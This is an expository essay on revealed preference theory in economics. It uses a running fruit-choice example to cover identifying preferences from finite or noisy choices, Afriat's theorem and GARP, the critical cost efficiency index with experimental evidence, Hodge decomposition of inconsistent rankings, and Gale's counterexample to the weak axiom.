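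With this restriction, Alice can always tell two continuous candidates apart. Suppose candidate A ranks x at least as high as y, and candidate B ranks y strictly above x. By continuity, B also ranks everything close to y above everything close to x. By local strictness, A ranks some x′ close to x strictly above some y′ close to y, and by continuity it also ranks everything close enough to x′ above everything close enough to y′. Alice eventually offers one of these pairs, and because the candidates strictly disagree about it, Bob's choice rules out one of them.

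This is enough for the full, infinite set of choices, but Alice's finite-stage picks need one more condition. The rivals in the juice example are all locally strict, but the preference they approach is not, because it ranks 0 at least as high as every other amount, including those near 0 and near 1. She therefore needs a closed class, meaning one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its preferences.

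The convergence theorem then holds, given a mild technical condition on the set of options. If the class is closed, all its preferences are locally strict, and at every stage some preference in it rationalises Bob's choices, then Alice's picks converge to a preference in the class, and the limit is the same whichever picks she makes. In the proof, the feasible set at each stage is closed, non-empty and contained in the previous one. Because the space of continuous preferences is compact, these sets have at least one member in common, and the argument about A and B shows that they have at most one.

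Expected utility over a finite list of prizes meets both conditions once Alice excludes complete indifference. It is locally strict because if Bob likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, mixing a tiny chance of an apple into L and the same chance of a cherry into M makes L strictly better. Alice can use only lotteries that give each of the three fruits at least a 30% chance, because an expected utility preference over this small region determines the preference over all other lotteries.

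For baskets of goods, the usual restriction is monotonicity, the assumption that Bob strictly prefers more of every good. It excludes the juice rivals, whose utility decreases between 0 and 1/k. It also lets Alice infer many preferences from one choice, as Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2020) explain in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data*. If Bob chooses basket x over basket y, he must strictly prefer any basket with more of every good than x to any basket with less of every good than y. They show that, for continuous and monotone preferences, finitely many choices can reveal Bob's preference between the baskets in all but an arbitrarily small share of the possible pairs.

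The limit of Alice's picks is a preference, which may not have a utility function. Chambers and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Birgit Grodal in which Bob is indifferent between one basket and several others that he ranks strictly among themselves. His indifference is not transitive, so no utility function represents his preference. But if Alice never offers exactly that basket, a transitive preference fits his choices at every finite stage. She can exclude such cases by assuming upper and lower bounds on how fast utility rises with the quantity of each good.

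### Mistakes and changing tastes

Real choices are noisier than this. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people are consistent in about 75–85% of repeated choices between risky options. If Bob errs independently each time, 80% consistency means he errs about 11% of the time.

Chambers and colleagues have a version of their theorem for this case. Alice now draws pairs at random, from a distribution that covers all the options and almost never produces a tie. Bob takes the option he prefers with a probability above one half, which may vary from pair to pair. Alice picks the preference in her class that disagrees with the fewest of his choices. If her class is closed and every preference in it is locally strict, the probability that her estimate is off by more than any given margin falls to zero as the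 number of choices grows.

For example, if Bob errs on 11% of all pairs, his true preference agrees with 89% of his choices in the long run. A rival preference that reverses a tenth of the pairs agrees with 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 11%, or about 81%. Alice doesn't need to know the error rate to see that the rival does worse. The method would fail if Bob's mistakes were systematic, so that for some pairs he usually chose the option he liked less.

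It may also need a lot of data. For three prizes, uniformly drawn lotteries and an error rate that stays clearly below one half, the number of choices that guarantees a given accuracy rises by a factor of 65,536 when the permitted error is halved. This is only an upper bound, and Alice should do much better by choosing her questions than by drawing them at random.

She can also learn more if she knows how the mistakes arise. In the logit model, which Chen and Liu build on, Bob chooses i over j with probability

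e^V(i) / (e^V(i) + e^V(j)),

where V is his utility before the error. The logarithm of the odds is then V(i) − V(j). If he takes the apple over the banana 60% of the time, and the banana over the cherry 97.5% of the time, the gaps are about 0.41 and 3.66, a ratio of nine to one. Alice has measured the gaps without offering any lotteries. But this information comes from the assumed formula as much as from Bob. If his errors follow a normal distribution instead, the same frequencies give a ratio of less than eight to one.

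Inconsistent choices could also mean that Bob's tastes change from day to day. Alice would then want to know how often he has each preference, and *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) notes that choice frequencies generally don't settle this. Here is a simple case with four fruits:

- **Bob.** On half his days, he ranks them apple, banana, cherry, date. On the other half, he ranks them banana, apple, date, cherry.
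- **Dave.** On half his days, he ranks them apple, banana, date, cherry. On the other half, he ranks them banana, apple, cherry, date.

Whichever fruits Alice offers, Bob chooses each one as often as Dave does, but the two choose differently among lotteries. Suppose she offers four coin flips at once: apple or cherry, apple or date, banana or cherry, and banana or date. Bob always takes either the apple-or-cherry flip or the banana-or-date flip, while Dave always takes one of the other two. Choices among lotteries reveal the whole distribution of preferences if each preference follows expected utility theory. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* finds that this remains true for a theory in which people are averse to disappointment, but fails for weighted expected utility, even though that theory departs only slightly from expected utility theory.

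### From preferences to utilities

Suppose Alice's estimates of Bob's preference do converge. The utilities she writes down for him may still go wrong, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, point out. Say that at stage k she uses

u(apple) = 1 + 1/k, u(banana) = 1 + 0.9/k, u(cherry) = 1.

At every stage Alice's numbers represent Bob's preference perfectly, because they are his utilities on a scale with a = 1/k and b = 1. But as k grows they approach 1, 1 and 1, the trivial function, which carries no information about him. The uniqueness theorem doesn't prevent this, because it lets Alice choose a new unit at each stage.

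Fixing the unit and the zero in advance solves the problem. Chambers and colleagues prove this for lotteries over sums of money, where Alice knows beforehand that more money is better. She gives the smallest sum a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1 at every stage. If her estimated preferences converge to Bob's, and both her estimates and his preferences follow expected utility theory, then her utilities also converge to his.

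The proof uses the standard gamble, in which the utility of $50 on this scale is the chance of the top prize that is exactly as good as $50. Suppose Alice's estimates of this chance approached 0.7, but Bob's true figure was 0.6. Then $50 would be equivalent to a 70% chance of the top prize under the limit of her estimated preferences. But that limit is Bob's own preference, so he would be indifferent between a 60% and a 70% chance of the same prize, which contradicts the assumption that he prefers more money.

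### Choices from budgets

Preferences are harder to recover from shopping records, because these show only which basket a household bought out of everything it could afford. In an example by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, two different preferences lead to the same purchases, although a direct choice between the right two baskets would tell them apart.

Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, gave a condition that excludes such cases. It applies to preferences that are continuous, monotone and convex, where convex means that mixing two equally good baskets never makes the household worse off. Let x and y be equally good baskets, let z be a basket close to x, and let R(z) be the set of baskets at least as good as z. Within any bounded region of baskets that contain some of every good, there must be a fixed number H such that

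distance from x to R(z) ≤ H · distance from y to R(z).

The condition prevents indifference curves, the lines that join equally good baskets, from squeezing together too sharply. If the household always has a single best basket, two different preferences that satisfy the condition will lead to different purchases at some prices.

*Exact inference from finite market data* (Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis, 2021) extends this to finite records. If the household strictly prefers one basket to another, and the observed prices eventually come close to all possible prices, then a finite number of purchases reveals that preference. The number depends on the pair, so after any fixed number of purchases some pairs remain undecided. The result fails without Mas-Colell's condition. Malhotra and colleagues find this surprising because no finite set of purchases can show whether a household satisfies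 the condition.

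## Why consistent choices are more than a utility function needs

If Bob has a ranking of ten fruits, Alice can find it by offering him at most 22 well-chosen pairs. Ten fruits form 45 pairs, so she can then predict his choices from the remaining pairs. If Bob has no ranking, some of these predictions will probably fail, so the remaining choices help Alice check whether he has a utility function.

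### Counting the ways to be inconsistent

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if Bob chooses one option from each pair, his choices can form 2^(n(n − 1)/2) different patterns. Each strict ranking determines one pattern, and any two different rankings disagree about at least one pair, so exactly n! of these patterns agree with a strict ranking.

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns of choice | Patterns that fit a strict ranking | Patterns that weakly fit a non-trivial function |
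|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 480 |
| 10 | 45 | 35 trillion | 3.6 million | 1.4 trillion |

With three fruits, only the two circular patterns don't fit a ranking, so someone who flipped a coin for every choice would look consistent three times out of four. With five fruits, that chance falls to about 12%, and with ten it is about one in ten million.

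The last column uses the weaker standard by which we call an agent coherent. A non-trivial function weakly fits Bob's choices whenever the fruits can be split into two groups so that he takes every fruit in one group over every fruit in the other. With ten fruits, about 4% of patterns meet this standard. Some of these patterns contain cycles, as in the earlier example with the date. If Bob's choices cycle through nine of the fruits but he takes the tenth over each of them, the function that fits predicts only nine of his 45 choices.

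### An extra lottery

A utility function is overdetermined when the experiments impose more independent conditions than it has free values. Lotteries are the clearest example, because each indifference between two lotteries gives an equation that the utilities must satisfy.

Suppose Bob ranks four prizes, A, B, C and D, from worst to best. Alice sets u(A) = 0 and u(D) = 1, then uses two standard gambles to find u(B) and u(C). Bob is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 40% chance of D and a 60% chance of A, so u(B) = 0.4. He is also indifferent between C and a gamble with an 80% chance of D and a 20% chance of A, so u(C) = 0.8.

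Now Alice offers him B against an even chance of A or C. The lottery has expected utility

0.5·u(A) + 0.5·u(C) = 0.5·0 + 0.5·0.8 = 0.4,

so Bob must be indifferent again. If he isn't, no utility function fits all three answers, because Alice has no free values left to adjust. The third experiment tests the independence axiom. Bob regards C as equal to an 80% chance of D, so an even chance of C should be equal to a 40% chance of D, which he has already said is equal to B.

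Alice doesn't need exact measurements for this test. Suppose she knows only that u(B) is between 0.39 and 0.41, and u(C) between 0.79 and 0.81. A 45% chance of C, with A otherwise, is then worth at most 0.365, and a 55% chance is worth at least 0.434. Bob should therefore prefer B to the first lottery and the second lottery to B. Alice can make any number of such predictions, because new lotteries over the same four prizes add conditions to test but no new utilities to estimate.

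### When a good fit is evidence

Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that Bob follows a strict ranking and that he flips a coin for each choice. If he chooses consistently among three fruits, the odds that he has a ranking rise only to 4 to 3. After consistent choices among five fruits, they are about 8.5 to 1, and after ten fruits, nearly ten million to 1. So a utility function that fits Bob's choices is hardly any evidence that he is coherent when the choices are few, but can be strong evidence when they are many.

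The number of choices matters less than whether they could have conflicted. If Alice offers Bob apple or banana, banana or cherry, cherry or date, and date or elderberry, he can answer in 16 ways, and a strict ranking fits every one of them. These comparisons form a chain, so they can't reveal a cycle, and the same is true of the redescribed options of Broome's traveller Maurice. A longer record also gives no more support to a tailor-made function, because each new choice adds a new free value to the function.

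An agent without a ranking of fruits may still choose consistently rather than at random. A machine that always takes the fruit whose name comes first in the alphabet would pass all 45 comparisons. It is coherent by our definition, and the function Alice infers will correctly predict its choices among these fruits. But if she relabels the fruits in Dutch, some of her predictions may fail. To find out whether an agent responds to the fruit or to its name, Alice has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

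With those qualifications, I think the inference from fit to coherence is sound and supports predictions. If Bob has followed one ranking through 44 comparisons where he could have departed from it, it would be surprising if he did so in the 45th.

### Purchases that no utility function explains

Shopping records need a different kind of count, because Alice learns from each purchase about infinitely many baskets, namely all those that Bob could have afforded and didn't buy. A utility function over baskets of goods also has infinitely many free values, but that doesn't guarantee that some function will fit any finite set of purchases.

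Suppose Bob has $10 a week to spend on apples and bananas, can buy fractions of a fruit, and always prefers more fruit to less. The numbers are rescaled from Echenique (2021), *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Bob buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 4 apples, 8 bananas | $5 |
| Week 2 | $1.00 | $0.50 | 10 apples | $8 |

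In week 1, Bob could have bought 10 apples for $5 and spent the other $5 on bananas. He bought 4 apples and 8 bananas instead, so he must like that basket more than 10 apples alone. In week 2, he could have bought 4 apples and 8 bananas for $8 and had $2 left for more fruit. He bought 10 apples instead, so he must like 10 apples more than 4 apples and 8 bananas. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

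### Afriat's theorem

In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat showed exactly which sets of purchases a utility function can explain. The data are T purchases. In purchase t, Bob faces prices pₜ and buys basket xₜ. Write pₜ·x for the cost of basket x at those prices, and define two relations:

- xₜ R xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning that Bob could have afforded xₛ when he bought xₜ.
- xₜ P xₛ if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ, meaning that he could have afforded xₛ with money to spare.

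If Bob maximises a utility function that increases with every good, the first relation implies that xₜ has at least as much utility as xₛ, and the second implies that it has more. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles with a strict step in them. However Alice numbers the purchases, she must never find

x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ and xₖ P x₁.

A utility maximiser obviously satisfies GARP, since otherwise x₁ would have more utility than itself. Afriat's surprising result was the converse. As Dziewulski and colleagues state the theorem in their survey, the following are equivalent:

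1. The purchases fit some preference relation under which every basket has a better one arbitrarily close to it.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ·(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).
4. The purchases fit a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function.

In the third statement, uₜ is the utility of the basket Bob bought in purchase t, and λₜ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to him at the time. For the two weeks above, the inequalities are

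u₂ ≤ u₁ − 5λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −5λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Now suppose that in week 2 Bob had bought 2 apples and 16 bananas, which also cost $10. That basket would have cost $17 in week 1, so he couldn't have afforded it then. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 7λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, and u₁ = 0, u₂ = 2, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfies both. From these numbers Alice can build a utility function for every basket of a apples and b bananas:

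U(a, b) = the smaller of (0.5a + b − 10) and (2 + a + 0.5b − 10).

The first expression is u₁ plus λ₁ times the amount by which the basket's cost at week-1 prices exceeds $10, and the second is the equivalent for week 2. Any basket Bob could have afforded in week 1 makes the first expression at most 0, so its utility is at most 0, the utility of the basket he bought. Similarly, no basket he could have afforded in week 2 has a utility above 2. The general proof takes the smallest of T such expressions.

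The harder step is getting from GARP to the numbers. Dziewulski and colleagues sort the baskets into levels, and the top level holds those that Bob never reveals to be worse than another. Working downwards, they give each level a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities that limit it from above, then make each λ large enough to satisfy the inequalities in the other direction. They need GARP only to compare baskets on the same level.

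For 25 purchases, this makes 600 inequalities on 50 numbers, and a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution. A solution doesn't identify Bob's utility function, though. In the example, with both λs equal to 1 and u₁ equal to 0, any u₂ from 2 to 7 satisfies the inequalities. Andrews points out that an agent that passes this test can't fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same data, yet many utility functions may fit.

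The theorem assumes that Bob can buy any quantity of each good. Suppose he can buy only whole fruits and has $3. He buys an apple when apples cost $3 and bananas $2, and a banana when the prices are swapped. This violates GARP, but it fits a utility function that counts fruits, because one fruit is the most he can get either time. If he could buy the cheaper fruit and spend the remaining dollar on something else he values, this function would no longer explain his choices.

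### Why concavity can't be tested

A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two baskets is always at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities. Concavity is a substantial assumption about Bob's tastes, since it implies that mixing two equally good baskets never makes him worse off. But the first and last statements of Afriat's theorem are equivalent, so purchases that fit some reasonable preference also fit a concave utility function.

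Suppose Bob's real utility function is a² + b². He dislikes mixtures, so he spends all his money on whichever fruit is cheaper. The function a + b is concave and fits the same purchases. The two functions rank 9 apples differently against 5 apples and 5 bananas, and Alice could find out which ranking is Bob's by offering him that choice directly. She can't find out by giving him budgets, because at any prices that let Bob afford the mixture, he can also afford at least 10 of one fruit.

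When apples and bananas cost the same, Bob is willing to buy all apples or all bananas but no mixture. No concave function gives exactly those two baskets the highest utility. Alice doesn't see that he is willing to buy either one, because he buys only one basket at a time. Chambers and colleagues attribute the problem to this limit on what she observes.

### Measuring near misses

A set of purchases either passes or fails GARP, and a single violation is enough to fail. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly a set fails, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). For a number e between 0 and 1, xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if xₛ would have cost no more than e times what Bob spent on xₜ. Lowering e removes comparisons, and therefore cycles. The CCEI is the highest e (strictly, the supremum) for which the purchases satisfy GARP.

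In Bob's two inconsistent weeks, the other week's basket would have cost 50% of his budget in week 1 and 80% in week 2. When e is below 0.8, the week 2 comparison no longer counts and there is no cycle, so his CCEI is 0.8.

Many empirical papers would describe this as Bob wasting 20% of his income. Echenique objects that it is unclear what Bob could have achieved with less money, because no utility function fits his choices. If Bob wanted the same two baskets, he could have bought both at week-2 prices for $18 instead of $20, saving 10%. He could also have swapped the weeks in which he bought them and paid $13, saving 35%.

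Polisson and Quah (2024) interpret the index more carefully in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. If the index is 0.8, then for any margin above 20%, there is a well-behaved utility function under which Bob could not have saved more than that margin on any purchase and still reached the same utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, there is at least one purchase where he could have saved 20%, or as near to it as we like. The index therefore describes the worst purchase under the most favourable utility function.

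The CCEI depends on the worst case, so it can miss how often someone is inconsistent. In another of Echenique's examples, two shoppers each switch between two sets of tastes, spending 90% of the budget on the first good under one set and 90% on the second good under the other. One shopper follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while the other alternates. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. A measure by the economists Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks does distinguish them. It counts the purchases in the largest group that satisfies GARP, which is nine out of ten for the first shopper and five for the second.

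### Tests that a random chooser would pass

A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. Suppose someone picks a basket at random from each of the two budget lines in the fruit example. Their purchases violate GARP only if they spend less than a third of their money on the cheaper fruit in both weeks, which happens one time in nine. So eight out of nine random choosers would get a perfect score, and none could score below 0.5.

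Some sets of budgets make it impossible to detect inconsistent choices. If prices stay the same and Bob's income rises, he can always afford last year's basket but could never have afforded this year's basket last year, so he will satisfy GARP whatever he buys.

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea of a random benchmark to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines. In 1987 Stephen Bronars turned this into a measure of a test's power, the share of simulated random choosers who violate GARP. In the example with two weeks of fruit, the test has a power of 1/9. It is easy to do better than uniformly random choice, so some later studies draw the simulated choices from what people actually chose.

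### What people do

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large experiment of this kind. Their subjects were 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands, and each made 25 decisions. In each decision, the subject chose a position on a straight line on a graph, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The slope of the line set the price of blue points in terms of red ones. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 rounds, and the subject received €0.25 for each point that counted in that round.

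| | Subjects | 25,000 simulated random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCEI | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| Share with a CCEI above 0.925 | more than half | about 5% |
| Share with no violations of GARP | 22.8% | 0% |

Every random chooser violated GARP, so the test had a power of one, and Choi and colleagues could rule out luck as the explanation for the subjects' consistency. On average, a subject's largest consistent group contained 22.4 of the 25 choices. Most subjects were therefore much more consistent than random choosers, but fewer than a quarter were strictly coherent, meaning that one increasing utility function fitted all their choices.

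Mean scores also varied by age, from 0.920 for people under 35 to 0.843 for those aged 65 or over. Among households with similar income, education and family structure, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. Choi and colleagues found that this association changed little when they controlled for other factors, such as past income. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the test reflects something about how people make decisions outside the experiment.

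An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers tested 93 students and staff at Berkeley and found a mean CCEI of 0.954, even though it used 50 budgets, which makes the test harder to pass. Consistency in one sample is evidently a poor guide to consistency in people generally.

A perfect score also doesn't show that someone chose sensibly. A subject who always puts everything in the blue account satisfies GARP, because the choices maximise the number of blue points. But the two accounts are equally likely to count, so whenever blue points cost more, the subject could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing red. Choi and colleagues tested for this by adding a mirror image of each decision, with the colours swapped, and recomputing the index. The mean fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Adding the mirror images in effect requires a utility function to treat 20 blue and 41 red points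 as the same outcome as 41 blue and 20 red.

Expected utility theory demands still more. Suppose a blue point costs twice as much as a red one, and a subject chooses 15 blue and 30 red. On another line, a blue point costs only 1.5 times as much, and the subject chooses 10 blue and 35 red. These choices satisfy GARP, even with their mirror images added. But if the subject maximises expected utility with a smooth, concave function u, the ratio of marginal utilities must equal the ratio of prices:

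u′(15)/u′(30) = 2 and u′(10)/u′(35) = 1.5.

Marginal utility never rises as the prize grows, so u′(10) is at least u′(15), and u′(35) is at most u′(30). The second ratio must therefore be at least 2, which contradicts the second equation.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, argue that the CCEI can't detect failures like this one, because it shrinks budgets and the failures come from the budgets' slopes. They instead measure how much the prices, the subject's beliefs or the marginal utilities would have to change for expected utility to fit the choices. They applied this measure to the Dutch data and two other experiments with over 1,000 subjects each, and found that people with a CCEI close to one varied widely in how closely their choices fitted expected utility. This matters for Alice because the methods that recover utilities up to unit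 and zero rely on expected utility.

Even fewer people get a perfect score on a harder test. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 subjects divided their money among three accounts. One account had a known one-in-three chance of paying out, but the subjects didn't know how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two. Only 20 subjects' choices fitted an increasing utility function exactly, and nobody's fitted expected utility with equal chances for the three accounts. When near misses were allowed, 28.6% of subjects scored above 0.9 on a version of the CCEI for expected utility, and 68.2% did so for a broader class of functions that permits an aversion to unknown odds.

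Not knowing the odds doesn't seem to have made people less consistent overall. Dembo and colleagues compared these subjects with others who faced the same task but knew that each account had a one-in-three chance. The two groups had very similar distributions of scores for both general utility maximisation and expected utility.

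## When every small test is passed but no utility function fits

Suppose Alice measures how much more Bob likes one fruit than another by finding the most he will pay to swap them. An extra dollar is always worth the same to him, so she can measure utility in dollars. Bob will pay up to $1 to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, a date for a cherry, or an apple for a date.

Any three of these comparisons fit a utility function. For example, utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for apple, banana, cherry and date fit the first three. But no function fits all four, because for any utility function u the differences round the ring cancel:

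[u(apple) − u(banana)] + [u(banana) − u(cherry)] + [u(cherry) − u(date)] + [u(date) − u(apple)] = 0.

Bob's differences add up to 4. He is locally coherent for groups of three comparisons but not coherent overall, so a trader could collect almost $4 by trading with him round the ring until he has the fruit he started with.

A cycle needs at least three fruits, so Alice might look for inconsistencies by checking every set of three fruits for which she has offered Bob all three pairs. There are no such sets, because she has never offered him an apple against a cherry, or a banana against a date, so she would find nothing wrong.

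Now she compares the apple with the cherry and finds that Bob prefers the apple by x dollars, where a negative x means that he prefers the cherry. This completes two triangles:

apple, banana, cherry: 1 + 1 − x = 2 − x

apple, cherry, date: x + 1 + 1 = 2 + x

Both sums should be 0, but then x would have to be both 2 and −2. The sums total 4 whatever Bob answers, so at least one triangle is off by $2 or more. Bob's tastes haven't changed, but Alice can now find the inconsistency by checking three fruits at a time.

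### Gradient, curl and harmonic parts

*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives a general method for separating these two kinds of inconsistency. Its aim was to rank things like films and websites from incomplete ratings, and to judge how far to trust the ranking. Let X(i, j) be the amount by which an agent prefers i to j, so that X(j, i) = −X(i, j), defined only for pairs that someone has compared. Any such X splits in exactly one way into three parts that add up to it.

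The gradient part consists of differences s(i) − s(j) in a utility function s, and it fits the data as closely as any utility function can in the least-squares sense. The remainder is made up of cycles, so each option's total winning margin equals its total losing margin.

The curl part is circulation round triangles. If the observer has compared all three pairs among options i, j and k, the curl on that triangle is X(i, j) + X(j, k) + X(k, i), which is zero if the three comparisons agree. The harmonic part is circulation round longer loops, with zero curl on every triangle.

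Suppose Bob prefers apple to banana, banana to cherry and cherry to date by $3 each, and apple to date by $5. His choices fit a ranking, but the amounts don't fit a utility function, because the first three comparisons imply that an apple is worth $9 more than a date.

| Comparison | Bob's preference | Gradient part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple over banana | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| banana over cherry | 3 | 2 | 1 |
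| cherry over date | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| date over apple | −5 | −6 | 1 |

The best-fitting utilities are 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the remainder is the original ring. The sum of squares for Bob's preferences is 52, of which the gradient part contributes 48 and the harmonic part 4. The utility function therefore accounts for about 92% of the total. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder as a certificate of reliability for the ranking.

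If the remainder is mostly curl, the ranking may still be reliable for options that are far apart. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. If the harmonic part is large, the comparison between two options depends on the route between them. In the original ring, an apple is worth $3 more than a date if Alice compares them through banana and cherry, but $1 less if she compares them directly.

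The split of the remainder into curl and harmonic parts depends on Alice's experiments as well as on Bob. The original ring is entirely harmonic. If she then finds that Bob is indifferent between apple and cherry, so that x = 0, the same circulation becomes entirely curl.

A harmonic part can exist even when there are triangles to check. In an example that Jiang and colleagues draw, six options agree on every triangle but not along the loop that runs through all six. The following amounts have this property:

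A over B: 1, B over C: 1, A over C: 2

D over E: 1, E over F: 1, D over F: 2

C over D: 3, F over A: 3

The only triangles are ABC and DEF, and both are consistent, since 1 + 1 = 2. But the loop from A through B, C, D, E and F back to A gives 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 10. Each option's total winning margin equals its total losing margin, so the best-fitting utility function is constant. An observer who checked only triangles would miss that no utility function explains the agent's preferences at all.

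### When triangles are enough

If Alice compares every pair, she only needs to check triangles. The theorem follows from the work of Jiang and colleagues, but it also has a very short proof. Pick any option r as a reference and define u(i) = X(i, r). If the triangle i, j, r adds up, then

X(i, j) = X(i, r) − X(j, r) = u(i) − u(j).

So u fits every comparison. The proof uses only the triangles that contain r, which for ten fruits means 36 of the 120. Fitting 45 comparisons with nine free differences in utility also leaves 36 conditions.

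The proof still holds approximately when there are small errors. If every triangle is off by at most 10 cents, u predicts every comparison to within 10 cents. Bob could still lose more than that to a trader, because the errors can add up around a longer loop. A loop through ten fruits divides into eight triangles, so going round it once could cost him up to 80 cents.

Alice doesn't always need to compare every pair, as long as triangles fill every loop. In the ring of four, one diagonal is enough. She could also compare each fruit in the ring with an orange. Each side of the ring then forms a triangle with the orange, and the four triangles' sums add up to 4, so at least one triangle must fail. In general, if she compares everything with one common reference, every inconsistency shows up in some triangle.

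A similar result holds if Alice sees only which fruit Bob takes and not how much he would pay. Suppose he makes a strict choice from every pair. If his choices contain any cycle, they contain a cycle of three. To see why, take the shortest cycle, in which he chooses x₁ over x₂, x₂ over x₃, and so on back to x₁. If it has more than three options, look at his choice between x₁ and x₃:

- If he takes x₃, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a cycle of three.
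- If he takes x₁, then leaving out x₂ gives a shorter cycle.

Either way, the cycle was not the shortest.

Alice can count the circular triples from each fruit's wins and losses alone, using a formula by the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith that Jiang and colleagues cite. With ten fruits, let dᵢ be the number of comparisons fruit i wins minus the number it loses. The number of circular triples is then 41.25 minus one eighth of the sum of the squares of the dᵢ. The count is 0 if one fruit wins nine comparisons, the next eight, and so on down to none, and 40 if every fruit wins either four or five.

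The argument assumes that each choice reveals a strict preference. If a choice shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the alternative, a non-trivial utility function can fit a cycle of three, as in the earlier example with the date, so a test on three choices would not detect the cycle.

### Menus and the weak axiom

Economists usually state results of this kind with two axioms. The weak axiom of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, is that if Bob chooses x when he could have had y, he never chooses y when he could have had x. The strong axiom rules out cycles of preference of any length.

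If Alice offers only pairs of fruits, Bob satisfies the weak axiom as long as he chooses the same way each time she repeats an offer, even if his choices form a cycle and so fit no ranking. If she can also offer any three fruits together, the weak axiom guarantees a ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that the axiom guarantees one when an agent chooses from every finite menu, and Amartya Sen pointed out in 1971 that the pairs and triples are sufficient.

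Suppose Bob obeys the weak axiom, and takes the apple over the banana and the banana over the cherry. Alice offers him all three. He can't take the banana, because he passed it over for the apple. He can't take the cherry either, because he passed it over for the banana. So he must take the apple, and by the weak axiom he must also take it when Alice offers only the apple and the cherry.

If Bob's choices from pairs are circular, no choice from the menu of three is consistent with them, because he has already rejected each fruit in favour of one of the others. The larger menu has the same effect as the diagonal in the ring, since it turns a cycle of three choices into a conflict between two.

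### Shopping with two goods and with three

When Bob shops, each budget gives him an enormous menu of baskets. Alice can't choose what is on it, so she can't offer him just three baskets and use Arrow's argument. Whether the weak axiom is still enough depends on the number of goods.

Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that, with only two goods, choices that pass every pairwise test can't form a longer cycle. The argument is simplest for a cycle of three. Suppose x, y and z are baskets of apples and bananas, and Bob buys x when he could afford y, y when he could afford z, and z when he could afford x. We can label the baskets so that the number of apples in y lies between the numbers in x and z. We plot the baskets with apples on the horizontal axis and bananas on the vertical axis, and draw a straight line from x to z.

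When Bob bought z he could afford x, so he could afford everything on the line from x to z. By the weak axiom he couldn't afford y, so y lies above that line. But when he bought x he could afford y and, by the weak axiom, couldn't afford z. The line from x to z therefore lies on or above his budget line for x, while y lies on or below that budget line. So y can't lie above the line from x to z, and the cycle is impossible.

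With three goods, baskets can go round in a circle, and no basket need lie between the others. David Gale used this in 1960 to construct a shopper who satisfies the weak axiom but has no ranking. If apples, bananas and cherries cost a, b and c, Bob spends his whole budget on them in the proportions

(4b − 3a) : (4c − 3b) : (4a − 3c).

Gale adjusts the rule when one of these numbers would be negative, so that Bob buys none of that fruit. In effect, Bob switches to apples when bananas get dearer, to cherries when apples do, and to bananas when cherries do. The following purchases come from the account by Hosoya (2022), in *On Gale's Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory*:

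| Price of an apple, a banana and a cherry | Budget | Bob buys | Cost of the next basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9, $16, $12 | $9 | 1 apple | $9 |
| $3.40, $4.40, $3.30 | $3.03 | 0.6 apples, 0.3 cherries | $3 |
| $4.10, $4, $3 | $3.03 | 0.3 apples, 0.6 cherries | $3 |
| $16, $12, $9 | $9 | 1 cherry | |

Each time, Bob could have afforded the next basket, so any ranking that explains his purchases must put one apple above one cherry. If we rotate the fruits and repeat these steps, one cherry must also rank above one banana, and one banana above one apple. The cycle takes nine purchases, no two of which conflict. Hosoya points out that Gale's original explanation excluded only smooth utility functions, but this cycle, most of which Gale left to the reader, excludes every ranking.

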